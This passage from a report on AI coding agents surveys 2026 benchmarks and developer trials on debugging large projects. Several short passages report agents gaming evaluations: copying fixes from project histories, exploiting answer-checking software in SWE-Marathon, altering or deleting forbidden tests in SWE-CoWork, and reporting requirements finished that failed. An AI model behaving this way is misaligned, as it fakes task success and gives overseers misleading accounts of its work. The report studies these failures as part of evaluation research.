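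The most direct comparison found no advantage for an ordinary debugger. In November 2026, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, gave one agent a shell, which lets it run any command, and another agent pdb instead. Both could also search files, edit them and run tests. Each agent attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times with each of two open models:

| Tasks solved | GPT-OSS-120B | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
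|---|---|---|
| Shell, one run | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger, one run | 40.3% | 49.6% |
| At least one of two shell runs | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| At least one of a shell run and a debugger run | 60.0% | 60.3% |

In any single pair of runs, the debugger agent solved some tasks that the shell agent didn't. But running the shell agent a second time added even more solved tasks, so most of the debugger's apparent advantage came from random variation between runs. Giving an agent both tools didn't help either. The models may have had more practice with shell commands in training, and Magnuson and colleagues plan to repeat the test after training the models to use pdb.

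Models also seem to run code more often than they step through it in a debugger. In the October 2026 experiment with short programs, Daxerer and colleagues let three current models choose which tools to use. On the rewritten programs, the models used the debugger in at most 6% of runs, while two of the three ran the code almost every time. Telling the models to use the tools raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with letting them choose, and took 2 to 17 times as many tokens.

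A debugger might be more useful for bugs that involve many parts of a program, but there is little evidence on such bugs. Only 22 of the 500 tasks in Magnuson and colleagues' comparison had a fix that changed three or more files. For failures like ZooKeeper's, pausing a server can cause trouble because the other servers may treat it as lost and elect a new leader.

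## How well assistants handle large projects in late 2026

Much of the evidence on how agents repair bugs in large projects comes from SWE-bench and its successors. AI companies have also used these benchmarks to compare new models, and the best scores rose from 2% in 2023 to about 80% in 2026. Those scores were less reliable than they seemed. The strongest agents do much worse on newer tests, though these mostly cover work other than debugging.

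### How a repository benchmark works

A repository benchmark replays a change that developers have already made to a real project. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains how Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs one:

1. The agent receives the description of a GitHub issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. Epoch removes the later history, which contains the developers' solution, and blocks internet access.
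2. The agent investigates the project, runs commands and edits files, within a generous token limit.
3. When it has finished, software runs a set of tests on the edited project.

The agent is scored on tests it never sees. These include tests that fail until the issue is fixed and tests that check that other behaviour hasn't changed, and the agent gets credit only if its code passes them all.

For the shop program, one hidden test might check that three items cost 15, and another that deliveries from suppliers still work.

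Automatic tests are quick and reusable, but they don't cover everything. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives documentation as an example, since it is hard to write a test for whether an explanation is clear.

### From 2% to 80%

The original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

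Some of the tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. In September 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including business applications. Some of these tasks would take a professional hours or days. Deng and Da work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

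OpenAI gives these figures for the best models on the two newer versions:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |

The rise from 2% to 81% overstates the progress somewhat, because Verified left out many of the tasks that were unfair to models. Better harnesses also contributed. When Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Even so, removing bad tasks could not by itself raise the score from 45 of 2,294 tasks to four in five.

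The high scores also come from the strongest models. The two open models that Magnuson and colleagues gave shell access in November 2026 each solved about 57% of the Verified tasks in a single run.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 82 of them (59.4%).

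In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers had created as part of their fix. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different one would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but the developers had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three.

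Models solved some of those 82 tasks, apparently because the answers were in their training data. If the tasks had been impossible, the maximum score would be about 84%, and the 80.9% from February 2026 would be close to perfect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the setting from a later version of Django.

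To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of the change. The audit didn't measure how many points this knowledge adds to a score. Since strict tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, the 80.9% could be too low or too high.

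OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. Investigating agents judged 200 of these broken, with a researcher making the final decision, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

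That estimate casts doubt on the 80.3% score, because if only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering this.

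OpenAI sells coding models and the agent Codex, so it has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust. But its published examples from Verified are specific enough for others to check, and Jiang, Huang and colleagues, who studied failed patches separately, also found tests that rejected correct repairs.

### Harder tests with fuller requirements

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) tests whether a project's maintainers could accept an agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The version in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* has 132 tasks.

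Each task has a list of weighted criteria, such as correct behaviour and how well the change fits the existing code. A solution that misses any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on which criteria it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7, in third place, 28.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't necessarily complete 45.5% of the tasks, since it may have earned partial credit for solutions with minor faults and nothing for some that were nearly right.

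One type of criterion is directly about debugging. The instructions describe a bug in one part of the code, and the agent must also find and fix the same bug in a similar part that the instructions don't mention. The incomplete Django patch for Chinese characters would fail such a criterion.

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, and the benchmark includes the company's own model, SWE-2. The results show no obvious favouritism. Of the eight listed models, SWE-2 came third on the previous version of the benchmark, with 50.0%, and sixth on the new one, with 23.9%.

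Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), from September, avoids the problem of remembered answers by using private code that the company licensed from other businesses. It has only ten tasks. Eight combinations of a model and a harness attempted each task eight times:

| Model | Harness | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
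| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs, four more than GPT-6 Astra. With so few tasks, that lead means little, and problems from a different ten companies could change all the scores considerably. Still, the results suggest that business software remains difficult when an agent can't have seen the solution.

The largest assignments are in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark from November. *SWE-CoWork* places agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues played by a language model. An agent starts with a short briefing and has to learn the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records. Each of the 101 assignments is in a different real project. The benchmark comes from the Californian company TokenWave AI and gives agents eight hours per assignment, according to the German trade article *Coding-Agenten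 scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026). The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files.

An agent completes an assignment only if its code passes every test:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed one assignment at most. A single miss is enough to fail a whole assignment, just as it is when one program has several bugs.

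The assistants had trouble both getting requirements from colleagues and meeting them. Even when GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, it completed only eight assignments, though it passed about 79% of the new tests. Claude Opus 5.5 usually sent its first question to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up.

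Two other 2026 benchmarks test changes that span repositories and very long tasks. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) contains 171 real changes that each required edits in more than one repository. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of five models, solved 58.48% of them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks so long that an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens. In June, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of these tasks. Agents tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of attempts, for example by exploiting the software that checked their answers.

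### How much of the difficulty is debugging

The benchmarks mix bug fixes with new features and other work, so these scores aren't failure rates for debugging. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches and changes that make programs faster. OpenAI describes the tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and Pro as coming from a history of feature changes, although Verified consists largely of bug reports. SWE-CoWork tasks that require an agent to add thousands of lines mainly involve building something new.

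A task that looks like a bug can require much more than fixing the bug. In one Real-SWE example, a company's billing service has stopped charging tax on its invoices. The agent has to work out why, but it also has to handle different tax rules for different businesses, look up rates from an outside service, report each completed sale to that service and print registration numbers on some European invoices. An agent could diagnose the missing tax correctly and still fail because it left out the registration numbers.

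Some of the failures involve skills that debugging also needs. Analysts linked many of Claude Opus 5.5's failed tests in SWE-CoWork to particular requirements. According to Cornelißen, in 56% of these cases the agent knew the requirement but implemented it incorrectly. Of the 826 requirements the agent reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. More thorough checking might have exposed many of these errors while the agent could still fix them. A programmer repairing a bug also risks stopping too early.

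Tests can also become unreliable because agents alter them. Agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of 94 SWE-CoWork assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests.

The most common type of failure in CrossSWE, at 44.2%, was an inconsistency between repositories. An agent building a feature across several repositories can introduce a mismatch like the one in the shop program, and an agent fixing a bug may have to trace such a mismatch.

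The overall scores from these newer benchmarks don't separately measure the share of bugs that agents can fix. The most direct evidence still comes from SWE-bench Verified, despite its flaws, and from *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, where agents only have to locate the causes of failures in distributed systems.

### What happens when developers use assistants

Benchmarks test agents working alone, but a developer working with one can explain an unclear request, notice a mistake and reject a bad patch. The best-known experiment with developers is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

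Tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). The developers' experience contributing to these projects may help explain the result. Someone who already knows where a bug is likely to be gains little from an assistant that has to search for it, and still has to read the assistant's changes. But the tasks also included work other than debugging, and the developers used the tools available from February to June 2025.

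METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these estimates of the effect of allowing AI:

| Developers | Change in time | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
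| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with no effect, and both probably underestimate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made developers less willing to accept such tasks.

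Time was also harder to measure than before, because a developer could work on something else while an agent ran. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of three times from AI. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much people's impressions had differed from measured times in earlier research.

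An experiment with a fixed task avoids the problem of developers choosing what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This supports the view that newer models help more, but the task wasn't debugging and nobody worked without AI.

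Checking an agent's work also takes time, often from someone other than the person using the agent. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million records of work at 718 companies and found that agents raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over into finished software. Reviews of code changes took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A company could therefore get more patches from its agents without a matching increase in bugs fixed, although Chen and Stratton didn't measure debugging separately.

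### The size of the gap

Assistants have improved at both short exercises and large projects since 2023:

| Year | Short programs | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 found every fault in 55% of students' help requests | Claude 2 solved 2% of the SWE-bench tasks |
| 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9% of planted faults | The best model solved 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks; GPT-6 Astra named 73% of the causal code in distributed systems |

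Short programs were already fairly easy for agents to debug in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, an early coding agent, fixed more than 80% of the short faulty functions in the HumanEvalFix benchmark.

The gap appears to have shrunk from about 53 percentage points in 2023 to between 19 and 27 points in 2026. It is 19 points between planted faults and Verified, and 27 between planted faults and the distributed systems. The second comparison is more like for like in one way, because in both tests the models only had to locate a fault. Neither comparison uses the same model and the same scoring on both sides, so the gap is a rough estimate.

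The strongest models almost never miss a single planted fault in a short program, but they fail on about one bug in four or five in a large project. The difference is smaller for messier exercises. On the difficult student programs that Tang and colleagues selected, the best models identified every type of error less than half the time.

The gap is larger for bug reports that give an agent little to search for. When a report on a distributed system included no stack trace and mentioned no relevant code, GPT-6 Astra's coverage of the code that caused the bug fell to 66%, about 34 points below the score for short programs. The gap is more than 90 points for whole assignments like those in SWE-CoWork, but those assignments consist mostly of work that debugging exercises don't include.
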